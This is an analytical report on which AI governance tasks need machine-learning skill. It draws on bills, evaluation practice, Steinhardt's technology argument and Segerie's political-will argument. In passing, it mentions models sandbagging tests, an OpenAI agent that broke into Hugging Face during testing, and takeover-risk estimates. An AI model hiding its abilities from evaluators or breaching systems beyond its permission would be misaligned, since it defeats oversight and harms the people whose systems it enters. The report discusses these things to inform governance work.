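# Which AI governance problems need machine learning expertise, and which do not

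## What is being sorted, and by what test

AI governance consists of the processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it in roughly this way and includes politics, economics, law and philosophy alongside computer science and engineering. Most of the AI systems that now worry governments are built with machine learning (ML), in which a program adjusts itself using very large amounts of data instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Few people have done ML work on large models, and AI companies pay them well. Anyone who hires, funds or trains people for AI governance therefore has a practical reason to ask which parts of it need ML expertise.

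This report sorts tasks rather than policy areas, which are too broad. AI safety law, for example, includes work for lobbyists and work for engineers, often within the same bill.

### One bill, six tasks

In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and other material on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. For a law like this to do any good, somebody has to win the votes, draft the definitions, design the tests, run them, judge the results and enforce compliance.

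Judging whether a testing law has the votes to pass takes political knowledge that nobody learns by training models. The U.S. Congress had not enacted the bill by February 2026, and by October it had passed no federal AI law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In September a group of senators was negotiating a related measure under which government auditors would test companies' products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass, because President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

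Writing the definitions takes ML expertise in some places but not others. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers any system that its developer trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, and compute is the processing used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP. (Ten thousand good AI chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take just under four months of continuous running to reach 10²⁶.) A legal drafter can copy that number from another bill, but deciding which compute to count is harder. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data, and it changes the weights and can change what the model will do. Hawley and Blumenthal's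 definition does not mention fine-tuning, while the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, expressly counts it. The difference matters to a company that builds on an existing model, and an ML adviser would probably raise it on a first reading.

The same FRONTIER draft has another kind of flaw. It numbers its definitions but cites them by letter, so a reader looking for "subsection (l)" has to work out that it means the twelfth definition. A legislative clerk would catch this mismatch, which an ML researcher has no particular reason to notice.

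Legislators usually leave the design of the tests to others. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act already requires companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and *Recital 114* adds that they should do so particularly before a model first goes on the market. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and someone has to write the questions and decide how to score the answers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes multiple-choice evaluations from open-ended ones, where many answers may be right and objective grading may be difficult.

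Testers also have to elicit a model's full ability, through prompts, tools or further training. In the voluntary code that accompanies the EU law, the European Commission expects them to match what a relevant misuser could get out of the model, using methods that include fine-tuning. A team that only types questions into a chat window may pass a model as harmless when a better-equipped criminal could make it dangerous. Choosing which decision the test will inform needs no ML, though, and France's national evaluation institute, in advice that UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) summarises, tells evaluators who are short of resources to settle that first.

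Running a finished multiple-choice test may be close to clerical work, but running harder tests takes technical skill. The Commission wants evaluation teams to have time to debug, at least 20 working days for most tests, and engineers who check the results for software bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, the teams should also have access to the model's internal signals and a version with the fewest safeguards.

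The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no standard for judging the test results. A developer that takes part and supplies the material may release its system whatever the tests show. The findings go into a report to the developer and into advice to Congress. Obernolte and Trahan do set one, requiring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimating that risk is partly technical, but deciding how much benefit would justify it is not an ML question. A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has reportedly shown to lawmakers would divide the judgement among several parties. According to Reuters, independent evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, the department could go to court, and a federal judge would decide whether to suspend the model.

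Enforcement needs investigators and litigators who can prove a violation. They would want an ML adviser to tell them which files to demand. Finding a large undeclared training run requires people who know chips and data centres.

### Who does what

Four kinds of ability turn up in that list, and they need fixed names.

Hands-on ML skill is the ability, gained through practice, to train, fine-tune, test and debug machine learning models. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a famous example. A more typical one is an engineer on the British government team that, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, has designed and run tests since November 2023.

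A generalist is someone whose main skill is legal, political, diplomatic or organisational and who has no hands-on ML skill. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made her career in politics and policy. She and Bengio each chaired a working group for the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

ML literacy is enough understanding to read a technical paper or evaluation report and question it, without being able to do the research or evaluation oneself. The Commerce official who receives an evaluators' warning under Anthropic's draft would need it. She could not repeat the test, but she should know to ask how many attempts the model got and whether anyone fine-tuned it first. Good generalists in AI policy often have this literacy.

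Adjacent technical skill means expertise other than machine learning (ML) that AI governance draws on, such as chip design, cryptography, information security, statistics or biology. An engineer who builds chips that reveal tampering has it, as does a virologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work. This category is easy to overlook because people say "technical" when they mean "ML", so a shortage of technical people in governance can be mistaken for a shortage of ML people. Reuel and colleagues use "technical AI governance" to mean technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, and they sort its open problems by the background a researcher would need. Only two of their seven backgrounds are ML, one theoretical and one applied, and they assign tamper-resistant hardware to hardware engineers alone.

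### The replacement test

The test is whether a task's outcome would get worse if an able generalist replaced the person with hands-on ML skill. The generalist would have the same budget, deadline and access, and could consult advisers.

If the outcome gets worse even with the advisers available, the skill is *decisive*, meaning that the task fails or goes wrong unless people who have the skill do it themselves. If the outcome gets worse only when the advisers are removed too, the skill is *advisory*, meaning that others can lead the task but must consult someone who has it. If the outcome stays the same even without the advisers, the skill is *dispensable*.

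The test works only if "consult" means having an adviser answer questions and comment on drafts. If an adviser could also write the whole evaluation for the generalist to sign, expertise would never count as decisive. For the same reason, management is a separate task from the work being managed. A lawyer may direct an institute full of engineers, but the engineers' work is still engineering. "Outcome" means what the task should deliver, such as a sound score or a majority, and not the fate of the whole policy, since a test can be well built even if nobody enforces the law that requires it.

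The same test applies to political skill if we replace an experienced lobbyist with an ML engineer who can call one. Political skill can be decisive in the same sense as ML expertise, and some tasks may need both.

The test gives some first guesses about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Machine learning expertise looks decisive for running the harder evaluations, because a generalist who doesn't notice that a tool failed silently halfway through a run won't know to ask the adviser about it.

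Drafting the definitions looks advisory. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a reviewer on the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that works on extreme risks from AI, went through the bill's text and found only "a handful of small issues". That is weak evidence, because it is one sympathetic reader's opinion and the senators may have had technical help from the start.

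A second case suggests that literacy can be enough to find a serious gap in a bill. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that a company offers to third parties. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. On that reading, the bill seems not to cover the event that prompted it, and a careful reader of the news reports could notice this.

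Winning votes does not seem to require ML skill. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator and former technology sales manager, wrote a state bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then called the bill "unfixable" and that it died in the state senate. If the White House meant that literally, better technical drafting would not have saved the bill.

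These grades are guesses because nobody runs the replacement as an experiment. The evidence has to come from cases where generalists led and from errors that somebody caught or missed. Grades can also change as tools improve. A grade alone doesn't determine where a given person should work, because that also depends on comparative advantage. Someone may be useful on one task and much more useful on another.

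### Skill and credential

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) that alarm grew and lawmakers came under pressure to respond. Coxon's warning took no technical skill to write, but it had much more effect than the same sentence from a novelist would have had, because he had worked at Anthropic.

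A researcher of Bengio's fame may persuade a Senate committee without using any technical skill. If so, replacing the researcher with an unknown generalist changes the outcome and makes ML skill look decisive, even though the committee was responding to a credential. A fair replacement test compares the researcher with a generalist whom the committee trusts just as much. Technical skill does matter if a senator asks how a technical test works and the witness has to answer on the spot.

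Governance does need a few people whose skill has earned them a credential and a hearing. But asking a well-known scientist for an afternoon of testimony is very different from staffing lobbying teams with ML engineers. The standing can also come from outside research. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined the calls for a slowdown that same month, and people listen to them largely because they run companies.

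Regulators can't observe skill directly, so they ask for documented evidence of it. The European Commission's indications that an evaluator is qualified include a PhD, recognised publications "or equivalent research or engineering experience", and the design of a widely used evaluation method. The alternatives to a PhD matter because someone can be a good tester without a doctorate, or hold one in machine learning without ever having debugged an evaluation. Obernolte and Trahan would require applicants for a licence to assess AI developers to submit their staff's technical qualifications. Whether a task needs ML expertise depends on the skill it requires, not on the credentials used as evidence of that skill.

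### Three views of what is missing

People who work on AI governance disagree about what it most lacks. Some say it lacks technical work, because officials can't regulate well without measurements and tools that do not yet exist. Others say it lacks political will, meaning the readiness of people with power to spend effort and take risks to get a policy adopted and enforced. Still others think informed generalists with access to good technical advisers should do most of the work. These positions overlap more than they seem to. For example, Reuel and colleagues, who argue at length for technical work, grant that many governance problems may depend mainly on non-technical solutions.

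## The case that governance lacks technical work

People who hold this view think that governments often agree on a goal for AI but fail to achieve it because nobody can measure it, define it precisely or check that companies comply. Even if a parliament votes unanimously that companies must test their models for dangerous abilities, the law won't work without a reliable test. An honest company can't know whether its model is safe to release, and an inspector can't prove that a dishonest company broke the law.

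### Rules that assumed missing tools

In *Position*, a paper for ICML, a major machine learning conference, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure in official documents. They examined the EU AI Act, two American documents (the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI) and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on deepfakes and other synthetic content. They compared the technical demands in these documents with what researchers could do at the time.

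| Area | What governments asked for | What researchers lacked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Less bias in training data (EU); protection of personal information (US, China) | An agreed definition of fairness; a robust way to stop language models from revealing personal details under attack |
| Compute | Notice of very large training runs (EU, US) | A method for checking whether someone is training a large model |
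| Models | Tests for serious risks (EU, US); reports on how developers protect model weights (US) | Any test at all for many risks; confidence that existing tests captured the rest |
| Output | Ways to label and detect synthetic content (US); no spread of "negative information" (China) | A dependable detector for content without a watermark; a way to hold a model to chosen values every time |

This survey is better evidence about enforcement than about adoption, because all three governments published their documents without waiting for the tools. Some gaps in the table also aren't purely technical. Engineers can measure a hiring system against several definitions of fairness, but even with more ML research, someone would still have to choose which definition to use.

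In the same paper, Reuel and colleagues argue that governments lack technical staff. They cite a 2017 source showing that, in the United States, fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates went into government and more than 65% into the private sector. Their best example is the Federal Aviation Administration, whose engineers did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The agency classed MCAS as low-risk and did not scrutinize it more closely. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and industry pressure contributed. The agency already employed engineers, so the lesson for AI is that regulators need technical staff who understand the particular system they are reviewing.

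Much has changed since 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the American reporting duty and the need for tools to enforce it. The testing gap has narrowed most, in China as well as the West. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 446* a Chinese test suite that covers 94 categories of risk, including sandbagging, where a model hides its ability from testers. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from three Chinese companies and in July 2025 rated two of them high-risk, according to ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. However, CAICT anonymises most of its results, which limits the public pressure on any one company.

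Having more tests doesn't mean they capture the risks, and good tests become less useful as models improve. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that METR's current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached. Someone has to keep building harder tasks, which supports the technical view.

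The compute gap has closed much less. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, still lists verification among the structural obstacles to governing the development of frontier AI. The shortage of people has probably eased. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim told a technical AI policy meeting in Washington that the subject had been niche four or five years earlier, and estimated that 200 or 300 people were attending.

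### A catalogue of unsolved problems

Reuel and colleagues followed the position paper with the much longer *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, in which they describe three functions of technical work. It can identify where governance is needed, as when researchers who track AI video warn early of better deepfakes. It can inform a choice between policies, such as requiring companies to register their models or requiring them to disclose facts about those models. And it can enhance the options, for instance by letting outsiders test a model well without seeing its inner workings.

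They then sort the problems by capacity, meaning something that people who govern AI need to be able to do:

- Assessment is evaluating AI systems and their effects on society.
- Access is getting to use models, including their internals, and relevant data without an unacceptable loss of privacy.
- Verification is checking a specific claim about a system.
- Security is protecting models, data and chips from theft, tampering and unauthorised use.
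- Operationalisation is turning principles and legal goals into concrete procedures or standards.
- Ecosystem monitoring is following how AI development, its uses and its effects change.

Each of the first four capacities can apply to four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (real-world use of a system). The other two apply to all the targets at once. Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Finding out what data a developer used is assessment, while confirming the developer's claim to have used a particular dataset is verification.

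One problem in verification and deployment is proving that the model a company sells is the one an auditor examined. A developer could give the auditor a cautious version, pass the audit, and then serve customers a cheaper, untested version. Customers would have trouble noticing the switch because they see only the model's replies.

Reuel and colleagues describe a possible solution. The developer loads the whole pipeline (the model plus the software that handles requests and replies) into secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer designed to keep outsiders from reading or altering what runs inside. After the audit, the enclaves produce a certificate for that exact pipeline, and the certificate goes into a public registry. A customer can later ask for a certificate with each reply and compare it with the registered one. If the developer has changed anything in the pipeline, the two won't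 match.

This method is hard to use in practice. Developers update models more often than auditors can repeat an audit, so even a harmless fix could leave customers with a model that doesn't match the audited one. The enclaves add a lot of computation, which for now would restrict the method to a few critical systems. Ordinary users would need a simple warning, like the one a browser shows for an insecure website. It is also unclear whether a dishonest auditor could use the arrangement to steal the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could also confirm that the weights match, but they are still too slow for large models.

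The catalogue lists this problem for cryptographers and ML theorists but not for people in applied ML, so an engineer who fine-tunes models for a living may be the wrong hire. A matching certificate also wouldn't show that the audit was any good. That depends on the quality of the tests, which the catalogue lists as a separate problem that does call for applied ML.

A list of open problems can't show how much each one holds governance back, and Reuel and colleagues don't claim that theirs does, or that every problem has a solution. The best source for the stronger claim that new technology can change policy is an essay by Jacob Steinhardt.

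### Steinhardt's argument

Jacob Steinhardt is an assistant professor at Berkeley and the chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to his profile on the site of MATS, an AI safety training programme. In February 2026, Clark, who had built measurement teams at Anthropic, endorsed the general thesis of Steinhardt's essay, *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*. Both men have worked in this area and have a professional stake in it. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* had already put forward the basic idea, urging people to consider technical work whose main benefit is to support rules and agreements. Its examples included hardware engineering and information security as well as ML.

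Steinhardt addresses technically skilled people who want AI to go well. If they work on safety inside an AI company, he argues, they do little to change the commercial pressures that set the company's priorities. If they go into politics, they give up their main comparative advantage and compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. He recommends building technology that changes what people know about AI and how difficult good behaviour is.

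He describes three uses for measurement. It can show people where things are heading, as decades of carbon dioxide readings did for climate policy. It can change incentives, because a company whose methane leak is visible from space has a reason to fix it. It can also make rules enforceable. American fuel-economy standards needed a repeatable test, which the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates the resistance of a road, made possible. In food safety, routine genetic sequencing of bacteria lets investigators trace an outbreak to its source and recall the right product.

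Falling costs, by contrast, can reduce the need for political effort. Once wind and solar power became cheap, buyers had a reason to choose them whatever they thought about climate change. Cheap pasteurisation made safe milk the normal product, and mandatory standards followed. Falling costs can also reduce a conflict between two goals, as better batteries did for clean air and convenient travel.

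For AI, Steinhardt wants public scores for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because companies already compete for places on capability rankings. He wants reproducible tests, since otherwise developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. He also wants testing to take much less labour. He notes that METR often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations. Transluce's tool Docent is meant to speed up that sort of analysis. Finally, he hopes enclaves and cryptography will let auditors examine a model without learning the company's secrets.

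### Did the technology cause the rules?

Methane is Steinhardt's leading example. He writes that infrared imaging from space led the EU to require "satellite-verified standards" for imported fossil fuels. The European Commission's *Methane emissions* partly supports him, because it describes detecting and quantifying the gas as the main challenge in cutting energy-sector emissions and says that the rules therefore focus on measurement. But satellites seem to play a smaller part in the law than his phrase suggests. According to EUbusiness, the Commission must set up a tool that uses satellite data to report large emitters around the world. Importers have a separate duty. From January 2027, new import contracts would have to meet the same monitoring, reporting and verification obligations, according to Linklaters' *Official publication of the EU regulation on the reduction of methane emissions*.

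In October 2026 the Commission proposed delaying that date by one year, citing high energy prices and supply concerns, as Xinhua's *EU proposes one-year delay to methane import rules* (2026) reports. By November negotiators had provisionally agreed on a two-year delay, to January 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). Enforcing the law had become more expensive, though the satellites worked as well as before.

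*Fake It ‘til You Make It?* (Rorke and Porterfield, 2026) offers a more technical explanation for the law's troubles, attributing them to missing regulatory guidance and rushed implementation. Officials had to tell companies what would count as compliance and, on this account, had not done so. In the catalogue's terms, that is a failure of operationalisation rather than measurement, so better satellites would not have prevented it.

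Steinhardt also says that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. Some may, but the overall record is much worse. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) alerts governments and companies to big leaks that satellites have spotted, and its director calls inaction in the face of such data "a choice". UNEP (2026) reports more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries. Only 13% of the alerts have received a response, and just over 40 mitigations have been verified. Several alerts may concern the same leak, so dividing mitigations by alerts doesn't give a repair rate.

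The alerts that did get a response still did a lot of good. One led to the repair of a decades-old leak in Algeria, and UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) compares the total climate benefit to removing a year's emissions from almost 24 million cars. Those repairs would be hard to make without knowing where the leaks were.

 

The fuel-economy case fits a more modest claim. Congress created the standards in 1975, soon after the Arab oil embargo, when the wish to save petrol was already strong. The dynamometer made the standards enforceable but didn't create the wish behind them. Sequencing similarly helps officials enforce rules against selling contaminated food.

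Carbon dioxide is a better example of measurement creating the demand for policy, because people could hardly have asked governments to limit a rise that nobody had recorded. The examples of falling costs are also fairly strong, but in those cases somebody already wanted the outcome enough to pay for it early on. Subsidised milk depots proved the market for pasteurised milk, and governments subsidised solar power long before it was cheap. Steinhardt's examples all come from fields where rules or better practice did follow, so they can't show how often a good measurement leads to no change. Overall, they are stronger evidence that technology makes rules workable when people already want them than that it makes governments want them.

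### How much appetite there is

So a good deal depends on whether governments already want to regulate AI. Steinhardt says that voters and policymakers both do, and that political will is therefore not the only bottleneck. He offers little support for this beyond the measures he has mentioned: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on frontier AI) and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, all of which he reads as expecting evaluations. These measures show some appetite for regulation, but not that it would survive a serious cost to industry, which is where the methane rules ran into difficulty. People who think political will is the scarcer resource would raise this objection.

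Supporters of the technical view have a good reply based on timing. Steinhardt expects AI to cause disruption that creates an opportunity for new policy, probably sooner than many people think. Political support can grow within weeks of a disaster, whereas a validated test or a secure auditing system may take years to build. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly assumes that building capacity in government institutions will take years, so it can't wait until the most powerful systems arrive. If they are right, the tools are worth building even while few politicians want them. But the opportunity may never come, or the tools may be out of date when it does.

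Steinhardt's career advice is sound for an engineer choosing between building evaluations and counting votes. It is less clearly sound for government jobs, on which the two main statements of the technical view disagree. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues encouraged ML researchers to join government institutes, take policy fellowships and sit on standards bodies, though they warned of lower pay. An engineer who tests models for a regulator keeps the advantage that Steinhardt worries about losing, while one who spends the year arranging meetings with legislators has probably given it up.

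## The case that governance lacks political will

On this view, AI companies and governments already know many measures that would make AI safer, but the measures go unused because too few people in power have been persuaded to insist on them. If so, another paper or test does little good by itself. The scarce skill is persuading officials and organising support for a rule, which people don't learn by training models.

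The fullest recent statement of this case is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026), published no later than 11 July 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. He declares a conflict of interest, since CeSIA does the kind of work he wants more of, and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He also says that he wrote the post quickly and expects some of its claims not to survive reflection. But he has worked in both fields, and in *The invisible side of AI governance* he describes moving from technical safety to governance two years earlier.

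### Known measures that go unused

One of Segerie's examples is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. People have advocated it for years and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but according to Segerie no country requires it, and more ML research would not change that.

He also cites SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its highest overall score was 35%, for Anthropic, while a company that copied every best practice in the industry would score 59%. Segerie dates these ratings to 2024, so companies may have improved since. The gap between 35% and 59% supports his argument, because companies could close it by imitating one another. The other 41 points are harder to interpret, since companies may not know how to earn them or may not have tried.

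Political will also matters after a law passes. Segerie worries that even plain violations of the EU AI Act could bring no meaningful penalties, and says the EU has barely enforced its Digital Services Act against social media companies. Better measurement helps a regulator prove a violation, but someone still has to decide to bring the case.

Segerie illustrates the stakes with estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world keeps making roughly today's effort, and at about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. After Greenblatt commented on the post that he now expects a much smaller reduction, Segerie changed the second figure to about 19%. These figures are one person's judgements. Greenblatt added that the benefit depends a lot on how well governments carry out the plan. Segerie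 thinks that how well they do so also depends largely on will. This is only partly convincing, because a determined government with poor tests would still carry out the plan badly.

### Four levels of engagement

Segerie describes political will as a series of levels that an individual policymaker climbs:

- At Level 0, she knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- At Level 1, she is convinced that AI poses an existential risk, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
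- At Level 2, she actively pushes for measures against that risk.
- At Level 3, she keeps pushing when it costs her something or when she is alone.

He wants the 100 to 1,000 people who set, enforce and explain AI policy, including advisers and journalists, to move up these levels. His typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0. The U.S. Congress is further along. Forty current members have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and that number has doubled about every five and a half months. He places these public discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts only about three members at Level 3. Support is therefore growing fast in forms that carry little political risk, which is weaker evidence of how many legislators would defy their party or a large employer.

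A more basic limitation is that the levels measure only agreement about existential risk. A senator who never reaches Level 1 may still fight hard for an AI safety law because she fears hackers or terrorists. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends looking for such overlaps between AI safety and other goals, provided that the proposal genuinely serves the other goal. Her examples include preparing for AI-related crises and improving a government's ability to follow what AI can do.

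Some officials are unconvinced for reasons other than a lack of information. After the 2026 AI summit in Delhi, the policy analyst Dean Ball reported that officials in global policy circles had heard about AGI and dismissed it, partly because they took it for an American imperialist idea. Segerie replies that they need to hear from advocates who are independent of American companies. That may be right, but it makes persuading them harder than getting more meetings.

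### What officials hear

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva. Segerie and his colleagues searched the 1,534 written submissions for exact terms. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, or about 34%. Only 32 discussed biological risk. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" appeared in one. Segerie concluded that fewer than 1% explicitly raised existential risk.

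An exact-word search misses anyone who describes the same danger differently. One reader had an AI model check all the submissions, and it found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie then used another model to check 64 that his own tool had flagged, and found about nine that referred to extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. His figure for explicit mentions of existential risk therefore holds up, but concern about losing control of AI was much more common than the word counts suggest.

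The submissions also show only what organisations chose to write. Segerie describes how around ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk because the drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. If many groups are this cautious, the low count is evidence of self-censorship as much as of ignorance.

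Companies have had far more access to officials than their critics have. Segerie cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. It counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, although companies may have weakened it.

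### Three researchers for every advocate

Segerie thinks the AI safety field is partly to blame, because it rewards research more than persuasion. His main figure comes from *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts by Jason Green-Lowe. Green-Lowe was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the U.S. Congress for strong AI safety laws.

Green-Lowe sorted the staff of organisations that work on AI governance in the United States by job title, using the organisations' websites and, for some staff, LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations, communications and engagement staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. This gave him 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

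Green-Lowe left out government employees, most professors and students, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. He also excluded technical alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, and anyone who seemed to want companies left entirely to themselves. He omitted CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. The 22 staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, are also missing. Neither of these last two omissions changes the ratio much. It would fall to about 3.1 if the ten CAIP staff were counted as advocates, and rise to about 4 if Epoch's staff were counted as researchers. A bigger weakness is that he didn't publish the list, so outsiders can't readily check how he classified people.

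Green-Lowe's ratio compares people who study policy with people who promote it, so it doesn't measure ML skill. His "researchers" include policy analysts who may never have trained a model, and he deliberately excluded technical alignment researchers, many of whom have. Turning half of his researchers into lobbyists might move hardly any ML experts.

He calls the ratio backwards because he thinks governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. He compares this research to surveying on a building site. A crew of 1,000 should have a surveyor, but in a crew of two, neither person should spend the year surveying.

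In a simple model, *A* advocates would each achieve one unit of progress without researchers, and *R* researchers each raise every advocate's output by a fraction *e*. Total progress is then *A*(1 + *eR*). One more advocate adds 1 + *eR*, while one more researcher adds *eA*. Whenever researchers outnumber advocates, an extra advocate adds more than an extra researcher, however large *e* is.

That result depends on the assumption that research is worthless without an advocate. This is plausible for an abstract paper on the merits of licensing, but much less so for a test that a regulator uses every month. Green-Lowe himself has no complaint about technical safety research and expects companies to adopt most of its good ideas unprompted, but Segerie thinks competition keeps them from adopting even the cheap measures. In the model, the hundredth advocate also achieves as much as the first, though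 legislators have limited time for meetings.

### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills. A former employee who later reviewed its record admitted that nobody really knows how much good this did.

The employee blamed the closure partly on funders, who seemed to hold advocacy to a higher standard than research and employed far more academic researchers than advocacy experts. But CAIP had also hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked important skills, including technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. Several people familiar with the funders thought these failings mattered more than any general resistance to advocacy, though none of them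 told the employee that CAIP had done more harm than good. Segerie, who did not know the funders' reasons, thought CAIP's strategy looked sound.

One closure can't show that funders undervalue advocacy, because a research group with the same problems might have closed too. The missing technical expertise is more informative, because even an organisation devoted to persuasion needed people who understood the technology, at least as advisers.

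### Objections and replies

Bad advocacy can do lasting damage. Congress rarely repeals a law outright, so a poor AI law might stay in force for decades. Ball prefers light regulation for now because he thinks hasty action would lock in bad rules. Segerie answers that the two mainly disagree about the odds of catastrophe, and that if the chance of AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is the greater risk. However, people who think the danger is high still have to decide which law to support, and a bad law could use up the chance to pass a good one. The former CAIP employee's more practical answer was to write an expiry date into the law.

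Advocates could also turn AI safety into one party's cause. Segerie says that AI policy is already partisan, but that doesn't rule out advocates making it worse. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, offers better evidence for Segerie's side. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Several Republican senators have also led efforts to act.

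Money may be the more immediate danger. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers go public and to spend some of that wealth on politics. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, which use similar tactics, and spending too much money through them could provoke a backlash. He notes that conspicuous industry spending has already made some candidates avoid the subject. He proposes a wider range of advocacy groups, so he is criticising how people build political will rather than the attempt to build it.

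Another objection is that a crisis will create political will on its own, since much of the safety regulation in aviation and nuclear power followed accidents. Segerie replies, following the activist Holly Elmore, that an event changes minds only if people already believe it would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that drew official attention to AI-assisted hacking earlier in 2026. Officials he met asked whether it was just hype, and even those who took it seriously seldom went on to consider other risks.

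Soon afterwards, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which tested this argument. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days but does not seem to cover the breach. According to MINT Research (2026), panellists on a podcast also questioned whether the Department of Homeland Security should hold the power the bill would create. Political will appeared almost at once, which counts against Segerie, but it led to a hastily targeted bill, which is roughly what he had warned about.

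The reaction in Britain is harder to attribute to the crisis. By October 2026 more than 70 members of parliament and peers had urged the prime minister to support a ban on developing superintelligence, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). But the campaign group ControlAI had been campaigning there for more than a year. In February, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) put the number of British lawmakers supporting ControlAI's campaign at 112. Some of the October signatories had probably made up their minds before the summer's incidents.

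Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* recounts that Trump, who holds the veto, rejected new guardrails in the United States even after the alarm over the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation.

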